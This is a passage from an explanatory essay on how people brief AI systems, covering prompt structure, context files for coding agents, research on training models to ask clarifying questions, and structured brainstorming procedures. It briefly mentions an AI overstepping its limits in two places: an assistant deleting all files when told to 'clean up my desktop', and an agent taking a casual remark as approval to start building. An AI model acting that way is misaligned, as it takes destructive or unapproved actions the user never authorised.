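The manager can write down more of the missing context before sending the request, without any help from the AI system. Length alone doesn't help much, since professionals who write long specifications for AI systems can still leave out a fact that matters. The manager needs a way to notice which facts are missing.

### Six parts of a brief

For work like the manager's summary, a useful brief covers its purpose, its reader, its constraints, the material to use or avoid, an example of a good result, and how the manager will judge it. This is a convenient list, not a tested one. A request that covers all six might read:

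> Please summarise the customer interviews for the finance director, who will read the summary on Thursday 15 October and use it to help decide whether to drop the product. Keep it to one page and don't name any customers. Use every interview in the folder except the March round, which is void. I've attached last year's summary of the support calls, which she found easy to use. She should be able to tell from yours how many customers would miss the product and why, without opening the interviews.

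The original request had ten words, and this one has 88. It states all five settled facts, but it says nothing about a recommendation.

| Part of the brief | What it brings out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision about the product | Whether the summary should recommend anything |
| Reader | The finance director, and perhaps the page limit | What this director finds convincing |
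| Constraints | The page limit, and perhaps the rule about names | Rules so familiar that the manager doesn't think of them |
| Material to use or avoid | The void March interviews | Other problems with the files that the manager has forgotten |
| Example of a good result | Length, tone and level of detail | Which features of the example to copy |
| How the manager will judge it | What the director must be able to learn from it | Standards the manager recognises only on seeing the result |

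Only the part about material points directly towards March. A manager could think carefully about the other five and still forget those interviews.

An example can convey some of what is hard to put into words, such as how many complaints the director would consider a pattern. But the system has to guess which features of the example matter. If last year's summary ended with a recommendation, the new one may too, even though the manager never decided whether it should.

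*PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) proposes a notation that gives each part of a request its own keyword, with separate ones for goals, prohibitions, material to use and material to ignore. A manager who reached the keyword for material to ignore might well remember March. Dovdon showed that several current models could interpret the notation when given its full definition. That doesn't show that people write better requests with it, and learning 48 keywords is a lot of work for one summary.

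### A test of eight fixed questions

*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) tested a similar list of eight questions: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Peng wrote each of 60 tasks in business analysis, technical explanation and travel planning in three ways: as a short request of 5 to 15 words, as structured data with an entry for each question, and as a prose brief. Three Chinese language models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Kimi) answered every version, producing 540 outputs.

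DeepSeek-V3 also acted as the judge. It scored each output from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well it served the user's actual intent.

| Kind of task | Short request | Structured data | Prose brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business analysis | 3.82 | 4.15 | 4.50 |
| Technical explanation | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.78 |
| Travel planning | 4.80 | 3.95 | 4.53 |
| All tasks | 4.34 | 4.09 | 4.61 |

Prose briefs helped most in business analysis, where a request to "analyse the market" could mean many things. They did worse than short requests in travel planning. Peng explains that most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want roughly the same thing, so the extra detail mainly gave the judge more to find fault with.

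The judge, DeepSeek, clearly favoured its own outputs, giving them an average of at least 4.9 whatever the form of the request. Prose briefs still scored higher, by 4.41 to 4.05, when Peng left out DeepSeek's outputs, so this bias doesn't explain their advantage.

A more serious problem is that nobody had independently recorded what the user wanted. For short requests, the judge had to infer the most likely intent, so it could easily have missed a mistake like including the March interviews. Peng acknowledges that some of the gain may come from the briefs' extra content rather than from conveying the same intent better.

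The result also depends on the measure used. Short requests beat prose briefs on all five of the more conventional measures, including overall quality (4.90 against 4.53). Peng rightly dismisses one of these, whether outputs obeyed constraints, because short requests contained no constraints to break and so scored a perfect 5. But that objection applies less clearly to the other four, and Peng can only suggest that the judge may have preferred the more polished style of the answers to short requests.

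In a separate survey, 20 people who already used a platform based on the eight questions reported needing about 1.1 follow-up messages per task with it and 3.3 without it. They were relying on memory, and people who disliked the platform had probably stopped using it. Peng is also affiliated with the company behind the platform.

On that platform, the user states only what they want, and a language model drafts answers to the other seven questions for the user to check. This saves typing and makes some of the system's guesses visible. If the draft named the marketing team as the reader, the manager would correct it. But the model has no information about March, so the draft would probably contain nothing about it for the manager to correct.

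### Can a brief say too much?

A manager who states every condition they can think of may find that the model misses some of them. Yang and colleagues tested this approach with the same requirements as before. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. When it stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them, missing about three, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent.

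Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models followed others less often even without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3 per cent less likely to follow an instruction to use analogies and examples when the prompt contained many other requirements. The manager's brief has far fewer conditions, and newer models may handle long lists better, so this summary would probably lose little.

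Yang and colleagues also used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45 per cent shorter and improved average accuracy by 3.8 per cent. The program tended to drop requirements about format, which models often met anyway. The manager can't run this kind of search, because it needs an automatic check for every requirement.

The page limit may still be worth stating, because doing so takes only a few words and makes an update to the model less likely to change the length of the summary.

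A long document and a long list of demands may be different problems. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave a coding agent one simple instruction, to put a particular comment at the start of every function (a named block of code) it wrote. McMillan put the instruction in a file of 25 to 500 lines and ran 1,650 sessions, including some with no file. Neither the file's length nor the instruction's position in it detectably affected whether the agent complied, and neither did a contradictory instruction in a second file.

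Compliance did fall within a session, though not steadily. The odds that the agent included the comment dropped by about 5.6 per cent with each further function it wrote. This suggests that an agent may follow a rule at the start of a long job and neglect it later. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, and it was clear on just two of the three tasks long enough to test it.

These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' if the difficulty comes more from satisfying many requirements at once than from reading a lot of text. But the comment was also unusually easy to add, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would follow subtler instructions in a long file equally well. It does show why arbitrary facts belong in a brief, because in sessions without the instruction, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

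### Instructions written once

The rule about customers' names applies to every summary the manager requests, so the manager could write it down once and have the system read it each time. Many software developers already put a similar file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's main folder for coding agents to read at the start of each session. The file typically describes the project and sets rules for working on it.

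Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files with four coding agents. On 138 tasks from projects with developer-written files, those files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .21). AI-written files lowered it by 2 per cent, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23 per cent. The agents ran more tests and explored more of the project, but descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

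Extra context may still be useful despite this result, because of how the study was designed. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test fairly, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite them in detail, which filled in much of the missing information before they tested whether the files helped. The tests also checked mainly whether the code did what the new description required, so an agent usually gained nothing by following a project's other conventions.

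The agents did follow those conventions. They used a software tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should include only instructions that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project. By that standard, a standing file should include the rule about names but not a description of the interview folder's contents.

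In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no detectable effect on success in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while Codex's success rate went from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. By Khatri's estimate, it had a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

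Khatri examined the runs that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. One of these cases is less clear. The task required a program to renew its login before the login expired, but the agent made the program wait for a failure and then try again. If the request didn't say which behavior the developer wanted, this looks more like an unstated condition than a lack of skill.

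The same study gives a good example of a fact worth writing down. One project's file warned that running all its tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file always in view. The average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri made this small comparison after seeing the results, but the warning plausibly explains the difference, because an agent can't easily tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

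Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more general time saving in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They gave Codex 124 small tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md file, and the median time was 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it. They didn't test whether the code was correct, but they checked a sample of 50 to make sure the agent had made a real attempt. The saving is hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, in some cases also with Codex. The difference may come from the tasks, since Lulla and colleagues limited changes to 100 lines.

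Rules may improve results for reasons other than supplying missing information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that random rules and rules chosen by experts each raised a coding agent's success by 13.8 points on a selected set of tasks. The only rules that helped individually were prohibitions, such as not to reorganise unrelated code, and the ones that did harm were positive instructions, such as to follow the code style. "Don't use the March interviews" is also a prohibition, but it is useful because it conveys a fact about this task, which a random rule couldn't supply.

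### How much does the wording matter?

The manager could also try to write the same content more clearly. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied how well wording predicts success on 45,769 programming tasks that one coding agent had attempted. They measured the complexity of the correct solution, the size and layout of the project, and features of the request such as its length, sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns.

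Predictions based on wording alone scored 0.599, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the solution and the project together scored 0.861, and adding the wording raised this only to 0.863. Wording had more influence on predictions for tasks of medium difficulty, partly because the other features didn't strongly predict either success or failure.

This is some reason not to spend long polishing sentences, but it doesn't show that a request's content is unimportant. Al-Haque and Johnson measured how complex and ambiguous the wording was, not whether anything was missing. The manager's request would score almost the same with or without the sentence about March.

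### What the brief still leaves out

A list of questions reminds people only of the topics it covers. The manager's answers to Peng's eight questions would probably include the purpose, the reader and the length. None of the questions covers which material to avoid or whether to leave out names. With the invented chances used earlier, a system that followed everything the manager had written would still get both March and the names right only 10 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5). Stating the rule about names as well would raise this to 20 per cent.

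If the manager stated all five facts and the system followed each one 98.7 per cent of the time, as in the tests of single requirements, it would follow all five about 94 per cent of the time (0.987⁵). Agents that ignore clear instructions would do worse.

A list can name omissions that come up often. Peng's full format requires any request marked as subject to GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to forbid personal information as well. That rule would cover the customers' names if the manager remembered to mark the request. But a list with a question for every possible exception would be too long to use.

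Even a short list takes time. Suppose the fuller brief takes five minutes longer to write, and a bad summary takes an hour to fix. The brief is worth writing if it reduces the chance of a bad summary by more than 5/60, or about 8 percentage points. The full version of the manager's brief easily does that. If the manager could fix a bad summary in three minutes, spending five extra minutes on the brief would take more time than it could save.

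More time wouldn't make the manager decide about the recommendation. They may notice the gap when trying to write down how to judge the summary, but a form with a box for every answer may also tempt them to invent a preference. It would be better to write that they haven't decided and ask for any recommendation on a separate page, so that the finance director's copy could go out with or without it. To do that, the manager has to realise that the question is open, which may happen only in a dialogue or when they see a draft.

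## When should an AI system ask, and can it learn to ask well?

A question from the AI system could fill a gap in the manager's brief, but answering it takes some of the manager's time. Whether to ask depends on how much better the summary is likely to be with the answer, which decision theorists call the *value of information*. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question *a* as

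V(*a* | *h*) = E[max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*)] − max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*).

Here *h* is everything the system has read so far, *o* is the person's answer, *y* is a deliverable the system could produce, and *U*(*y*) is how much that deliverable is worth to the person. E is a probability-weighted average, and "max" picks the deliverable with the highest average worth. The first half of the formula is the worth of the best summary the system could write after each possible answer, averaged over the answers and weighted by their likelihood. The second half is the worth of the best summary it could write now. Subtracting the second half from the first gives the worth that the question adds.

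The formula doesn't include the time a person spends answering. Without that, it never gives a question a negative value, because an ideal system could ignore a useless answer. A sensible rule is to ask only when V is greater than the value of the person's time.

Suppose a question takes one minute of the manager's time. The system has a 10 per cent chance of getting the summary's length wrong, which the manager would need five minutes to fix. Asking about length saves an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, less than the minute the question takes, so the system should guess. Suppose there is also an 80 per cent chance that the system will wrongly use every interview, and a summary that includes void ones takes 40 minutes to fix. Asking whether to leave any interviews out saves an average of 0.8 × 40 = 32 minutes, so the system should ask.

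The system wouldn't know that the chance was 80 per cent. Most people who hand over a folder of interviews want a summary of all of them, so it might reasonably put the chance of an exception at 5 per cent. Asking would still save 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes on average, twice the time it takes. With these figures, the question about exclusions is worth asking if the chance of a mistake is above 2.5 per cent, but the question about length is worth asking only if it is above 20 per cent.

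The formula can only score questions the system has already thought of. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The system could ask what the family is eating, what wood the table is made of, or many other things. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food, but the system may not know about the catalogue. It might get further by first asking what the picture is for, since it can use the answer to choose its next question.

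The manager didn't mention March because it didn't come to mind, and for a similar reason the system could fail to ask. But the system's job is easier in one respect, because it can ask whether to leave anything out without knowing anything about March. It only needs to know that folders of interviews sometimes contain bad ones.

### Training a model by hiding details

M R and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to ask more valuable questions. They removed some details from complete descriptions so that they would know what each request was missing.

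The descriptions were long, human-written accounts of photographs. A language model broke each one into at least 20 details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each detail. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details, chosen at random but with important ones more likely to be picked, and had a model turn the rest into a short, natural request. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The eight details hidden from it included the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

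The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It questioned a simulated user, another model that had the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that a judging model found in that description.

In training, the assistant attempted each request 32 times. The researchers compared each attempt's reward with the average for all 32 and adjusted the model to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. Most attempts included the details that were easy to guess from the request, so an attempt beat the average mainly by asking better questions.

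The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient one, who might stop at any point. They tested both on 78 new requests. The table shows how many hidden details each version recovered when it asked no questions and when it asked a patient user exactly one question per hidden detail.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
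|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

When they asked no questions, the trained versions did little or no better than the untrained one, so nearly all the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses.

The number of questions was the same for each version, but the trained versions' questions were about 22 to 37 words longer. M R and colleagues also found that 31 per cent of the simulated user's answers to the patient-trained assistant contained at least two hidden details, although the simulated user was instructed to give one at a time. For example, a broad question about the sign could reveal the horse, the outline and the weathering together.

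Across all the tests with questions, training raised recovery by about 38 to 58 points. When the researchers controlled for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final description, the advantage shrank to 6 to 17 points, and in one of four comparisons it could have been chance. These controls probably overcorrect, because a good question gets a fuller answer. Still, the smaller advantage suggests that much of what the assistant learned was how to get more information from each question.

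The assistant did not learn when to stop asking questions. In a further test, it could decide how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details. With a patient user, the patient-trained version asked about two fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the impatient-trained version asked about five fewer. Both recovered 7 to 13 points less on average than they had with a fixed number of questions. The researchers had trained them only with a fixed number, so neither had practice deciding whether to ask another.

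M R and colleagues hoped that training with impatient users would teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but they found no clear sign that it did. With users who might stop early, the version trained on impatient users recovered 65.9 per cent of details, while the version trained on patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

### Do the questions work on people?

M R and colleagues then tested the untrained and patient-trained assistants with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. An assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. The system then produced a single image. Each person did this six times, three with each assistant, for 456 rounds in total.

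| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the final description and image came to the original than the participant's first prompt had, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant roughly doubled both gains with about two fewer questions. Adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions, its advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024).

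These are small differences on that scale, and nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the results. M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't show that people were more satisfied. The participants' first prompts had a median length of 74 words, so the assistant may have had less left to find out than in the simulated tests.

People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant but had more to read and write overall. They still finished sooner, perhaps partly because they waited less. The trained assistant generated about half as much text, and most of that was hidden reasoning.

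Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they ran out of questions. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn *what* to ask, but it doesn't test whether it can learn *when* to ask. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, which made any question about it easy to answer, yet they still left out useful details. The manager has no picture of the finished summary to consult and has to remember what happened in March.

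### Comparing a question with carrying on

M R and colleagues rewarded every recovered detail equally, but some details make no difference to the result. An agent choosing between two flights on the same airline learns something about the traveller by asking which airline they prefer, but the answer doesn't help it choose. Asking when the traveller has to arrive might settle the matter. The example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, who tried to reward only questions that improve the outcome. (This is a different team from the one that built AM-Bench.)

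Their method starts many runs from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would. The estimated value of the question is

average result after asking − average result after carrying on.

An agent that carries on can still ask its own questions. The value of a question is therefore only what it adds to the agent's usual behaviour, which is nothing if the agent would have succeeded anyway. The result includes a penalty for asking only if the test sets one.

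This also measures how well the agent uses an answer. The first formula assumes the best possible use, but real agents sometimes ignore what people tell them. If an agent ignored the manager's answer about March half the time, the question would save 16 minutes instead of 32. The value of a question therefore changes as an agent improves. Huang and colleagues kept updating their estimates during training, and average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings where they tried leaving the estimates fixed.

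A small additional model learned to predict these values from the conversation. Once trained, it picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only when that value is above zero.

With Qwen3-4B as the agent, CLEAT had the highest average score of the methods tested in each of the ten settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7 per cent, and the next best method scored 50.5. Some of its other leads were tiny, such as 24.9 per cent against 24.2 in telecoms support, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

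One of the tests, IN3, measures whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones. CLEAT made the right choice 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.7 per cent for the untrained model and 77.5 per cent for the best alternative. This is more direct evidence about when to ask than the study of photographs. Knowing when to ask didn't guarantee that CLEAT would get all the missing information, though. On AskMind, a test of requests with missing information, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9 per cent of tasks, although its final answer was right in 48.4 per cent.

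A separate component, which didn't change during training, supplied a list of things the agent could ask about, and the trained model chose from that list. If the list had no entry for material to leave out, CLEAT could not learn how valuable it was to ask about that. The method also needs a user who can repeat the same conversation many times with the same goal, which a simulated user can do but the manager can't.

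### Questions that people can answer

In programming, asking questions can recover a good deal of what a vague request leaves out. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models versions of real software problems with information missing. The models performed up to 74 per cent better when they could ask questions than when they couldn't, though that maximum may not be typical.

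Two of the same researchers later studied which questions help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite 500 software problems with some kinds of information removed. A coding agent succeeded on 23.7 per cent of a sample of 700 rewritten versions, compared with 43.8 per cent when the descriptions were complete. Error messages and similar evidence of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, although the sample was too small for a firm ranking.

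A question about something important is useless if the person can't answer it. "Which Python version?" is easy for someone reporting a bug, but "What is the optimal version?" requires a judgement they may be unable to make. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the rewritten description but present in the full one. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, rewarding it for not asking for information already given, not repeating generic questions, asking what the user could answer, and asking about the kinds of information that mattered most.

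One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included one that an ordinary user probably couldn't answer: whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting software adds.

Each model put its questions to a simulated user before a separate coding agent began work on 250 problems.

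| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three problems out of 250, which is best treated as a tie, but it asked about two fewer questions per problem. GPT-5 is also an old model now, so the comparison is weak evidence of how CLARITI would do against the latest ones.

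When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm because they fill the agent's working material with useless text, but answerability alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Questions from the version trained without that reward were only slightly less answerable than the full version's (34.1 per cent against 37.3). An early version, before any of the rewards, asked more answerable questions than either (38.2 per cent) but solved just 24.2 per cent of problems. It asked only half as many questions, which may be part of the reason.

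Even CLARITI has much room for improvement, since more than 60 per cent of its questions were about things that the full description didn't contain or that the user had already mentioned.

The manager could easily answer "Should I leave out any of these interviews?" A question like "How much evidence does the finance director need?" might matter as much, but the manager could find it very hard to put the answer into words.

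### Getting the answer and using it

On larger jobs, getting agents to ask seems to be only part of the difficulty. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents short, vague descriptions of 480 programs to build from scratch. Each agent could ask a simulated user, who knew the missing requirements, up to 16 questions. Agents seldom ask questions uninvited, but here the instructions told them they could, and on average they used between 71 and 95 per cent of the questions they were allowed. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the questions matched nothing in the simulated user's information.

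The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, still passed only 38.2 per cent of the tests. GPT-5.5 drew out more of the hidden requirements (73.7 per cent against 69.6) but passed slightly fewer tests (37.2 per cent).

On a smaller set of 50 programs, Peng and colleagues also gave the agents every recoverable answer at the start, attached to the vague description. Four of the six models did worse with this than with a complete, well-organised document, though the other two did not. Separate answers may be harder to work from than a document that presents the same facts in order.

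This matters less for a one-page summary, where the system has only a few answers to track, than for a whole program. For a longer report, it might help if the manager asked the system to combine the answers with the original request before it starts writing.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish some of the guidance they give their models about when to guess and when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

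This is close to a value-of-information calculation without the numbers. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that the user wants to keep the files, but losing them would set the user back a full working day, or 480 minutes. Asking first would save 4.8 minutes on average, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a broader guideline from an earlier version of the spec, to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Stating an assumption works well for details such as the length of a summary, where asking would take more effort than it saves.

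For agents, OpenAI leans further towards guessing. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says the company expects models doing longer tasks to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world. Deleting a file is clearly such an effect, but a summary that includes the March interviews does no damage until somebody acts on it. A system that asked only before actions with immediate consequences would probably not ask about March, even though the finance director might then make the wrong decision about the product.

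OpenAI has since updated its Model Spec. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The manager's request arguably contains such a premise, because asking for a summary of "the customer interviews" implies that all of them are fit to use.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It says helpfulness doesn't mean "naive instruction-following", and it wants its Claude models to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. It thinks rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that predictable behaviour becomes essential. It also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule even when the rule doesn't help the person could teach the model to put protecting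 itself from blame first.

By that reasoning, "always ask before starting" would be a poor rule. A model following it would ask how long every summary should be, and might learn to ask to protect itself instead of to help the user. But a model's judgement about when to ask is only as good as its estimate of what it doesn't know, and the evidence so far is that models are often bad at estimating this.

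Anthropic warns that its models may not always behave as the document describes, and OpenAI's models may not always follow OpenAI's guidance either. In AM-Bench, which included recent OpenAI models, agents usually went ahead without asking.

### Will people put up with the questions?

People hand over tasks to save time, and each question an AI system asks reduces the time saved. If a manager has to answer ten questions about a one-page summary, delegating it may save no time.

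The earlier estimate of one minute per question may also be too low. If a question interrupts other work, getting back to that work could take the manager much longer than typing the answer. If the question about March took ten minutes in all, it would still be worth asking when the chance of a mistake was 80 per cent, because it would save 32 minutes on average. At 5 per cent, it would save only two. The system can reduce the interruptions to one by asking all its questions together before it starts, as CLARITI does.

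In the study of photographs, people answered fewer questions when the questions were better, which is somewhat reassuring. But the participants were more willing to answer questions than most people, such as busy managers, would be. They had signed up for a study about answering questions, and the researchers paid them by the hour and promised a bonus for a good match.

Simulated users are even more willing to answer questions. In the photograph tests, the patient simulated user answered an average of about 8.6 questions per request, while real people answered an average of 2.81 from the same trained assistant. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the real people had written longer prompts and so had less to add. Even so, a system that needs eight or nine answers to do well may not get them from real users.

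Simulated users are also unrealistically well informed. All the users in *CLEAT*, *Asking What Matters* and *ICAE-Bench* were simulated, and they answered from a goal or a set of requirements that the researchers had fixed in advance. A real person may forget the relevant fact, misunderstand the question or answer hastily. The gains in those studies therefore indicate what questions could achieve with a cooperative, well-informed user more than what they would achieve in an office.

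Even the impatient simulated user behaved unlike real people. M R and colleagues had it stop after a random number of questions, whatever the assistant asked, whereas real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better. The researchers suggest that people keep answering until they feel they have communicated enough.

If that is right, it brings back an earlier problem, because people tend to think they have communicated enough before they have. The manager might answer one question about the reader and another about the purpose, feel understood, and tell the system to start before it asks about the interviews. A system that can expect only two or three answers should therefore first ask the question that would prevent the most serious mistake, and training with impatient users didn't clearly teach this.

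A question can also get an uninformative answer. In the photograph study, the simulated user was told to express no preference when the full description didn't settle the matter, and it did so in about 15 per cent of its answers to the patient-trained assistant. An undecided manager who makes up an answer about the recommendation creates a worse problem, because the system would treat that answer as a firm instruction.

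## How does structured brainstorming work, and does it help?

A system can also show the manager alternatives and a proposed design, so they can react to something as well as answer questions. *Structured brainstorming* is a fixed sequence of questions, alternatives and approvals that comes before any work on the deliverable. It narrows down what one person wants, and only one of its steps produces alternatives, whereas brainstorming usually means a group producing as many ideas as they can and judging them later.

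A widely used version is part of Prime Radiant's *Superpowers*, a free collection of instructions for coding agents. The programmer Jesse Vincent and his colleagues maintain the instructions as files called skills, which an agent reads when they are relevant to its task. The brainstorming skill applies before the agent writes any code.

### The steps and the reasons for them

Vincent has revised the skill several times. An earlier version, *Brainstorming Ideas Into Designs*, describes the steps in the most detail. It forbids the agent from writing code until the user has approved a design.

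The UT Austin lecture *Superpowers* gives the example of a request to make a program retry failed network calls. The request leaves open which failures are worth retrying, when to give up, which operations are safe to repeat and what test would show that the feature is missing. If the agent writes code straight away, whatever the code does becomes the specification by accident.

The agent begins by reading the project's files, documents and recent changes, so that it doesn't ask the user for information that is already there. Vincent made this step compulsory in October 2025, according to NewReleases' *github obra/superpowers v3.3.1* (2025). The agent also checks whether the request combines several projects, because the user would need to split them up before detailed questions are useful.

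The agent next asks about the purpose, the constraints and what would count as success. It asks one question per message to avoid overwhelming the user, and offers multiple choice where possible because choosing is easier than composing an answer. Asking one at a time also lets each question build on the last answer, but it interrupts the user more often. In a rival procedure from Nous Research, an AI company, the agent sends a numbered list of every question that can already be answered, with a recommended answer to each. It saves questions that depend on those answers for the next round. Suppose the manager has to answer four questions, one of which depends on another, and each interruption takes five minutes. Asking in two rounds would take 10 minutes, compared with 20 for asking one at a time.

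The agent then proposes two or three approaches, explains the tradeoffs of each, and recommends one. The alternatives show the user choices that the agent would otherwise make silently. Recommending one keeps the agent from handing the whole decision back to the user, which the October 2025 revision also tried to prevent. The recommendation may also steer a user who hasn't made up their mind.

Once the user has chosen an approach, the agent presents the design in parts of at most 200 to 300 words and asks after each part whether it looks right. People are more likely to read short parts properly, and they can correct a part before the next one builds on it.

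The agent writes the approved design into a file and checks it for unfinished passages, contradictions, excessive scope and requirements with two possible meanings. If a requirement has two meanings, the agent picks one and states it explicitly, so the user can see a choice that would otherwise have been hidden. But the check can't find what nobody has mentioned. If nobody has said that the March interviews are void, a design that uses every interview still looks complete and consistent.

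Finally, the user reviews the file. Only after they approve it does the agent plan the work in detail and begin.

### What the current version changes

In August 2026, Vincent's team began to scale the procedure to the task. SkillsCat's *brainstorming* reproduces that version, which has three paths. For a question about whether something is possible, the agent describes in a few sentences what it will try. For a small change to existing code, it presents a short design in the chat. Only a new project or a major change gets the full procedure. All three paths require approval before the agent starts.

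The user has to approve the design before the agent starts building. In one session, a user wrote "that scope is ok", and the agent took this as permission to build. The team responded in September by tying approval to the design, according to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026). The agent must also find out why the user wants something before it suggests features.

Version 7, released on 10 October 2026, is a complete rewrite of the skill. The agent now opens with one broad question about a real moment or a concrete picture, and offers a menu only if the user gets stuck. As it understands each part, it describes it back to the user and marks its guesses as guesses. It decides how much process the task needs after it understands what the user wants, and it does quick, clear tasks immediately.

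A multiple-choice menu contains only options the agent has thought of, so the change to a broad question is sensible. But a broad question is harder to answer, and the release notes include no test results for the change.

Version 7 also adds a "builder check". A second agent, which hasn't seen the conversation, reads the design and lists what it would still need to ask before building it. The first agent answers what it can, marks any minor decisions as its own, and asks the user, in one round, the questions whose answers would change the result.

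### The manager's summary as a dialogue

The steps aren't specific to software. Another plugin extended its brainstorming to non-software tasks in April 2026, according to NewReleases' *github EveryInc/compound-engineering-plugin compound-engineering-v2.63.0* (2026).

Suppose the manager sends the original ten-word request to an AI system that follows the older version of Vincent's steps. The system opens the folder and finds 24 interviews, six each from January, March, May and July. Nothing in the files shows that the March interviews are void.

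The system asks, "Is this for the product team, senior management or someone else?" The manager says it's for the finance director. The system then asks whether she needs it for a decision or as background, and the manager says she is deciding whether to drop the product. When the system asks whether one page would be enough, the manager says it can't be any longer.

It then proposes three approaches. It could group the complaints by theme and count how many customers raised each, write a short profile of each customer, or show how opinions changed from January to July. It recommends grouping by theme, because the director will want to know how common each complaint is. The manager agrees, but the mention of customer profiles reminds them to ask that customers' names be left out.

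The system presents the design, starting with the sources: "I'll use all 24 interviews, including the six from March." The manager writes back, "Not March. Those are void." The system then proposes ending the page with a recommendation on whether to keep the product. The manager almost agrees, then realises that nobody has decided this, and asks for any recommendation to go on a separate page. The system writes everything down, the manager approves it, and work begins.

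This is a favourable version of the conversation, and several of these matters could easily have stayed hidden.

| Unstated matter | Where it came up | How it could have stayed hidden |
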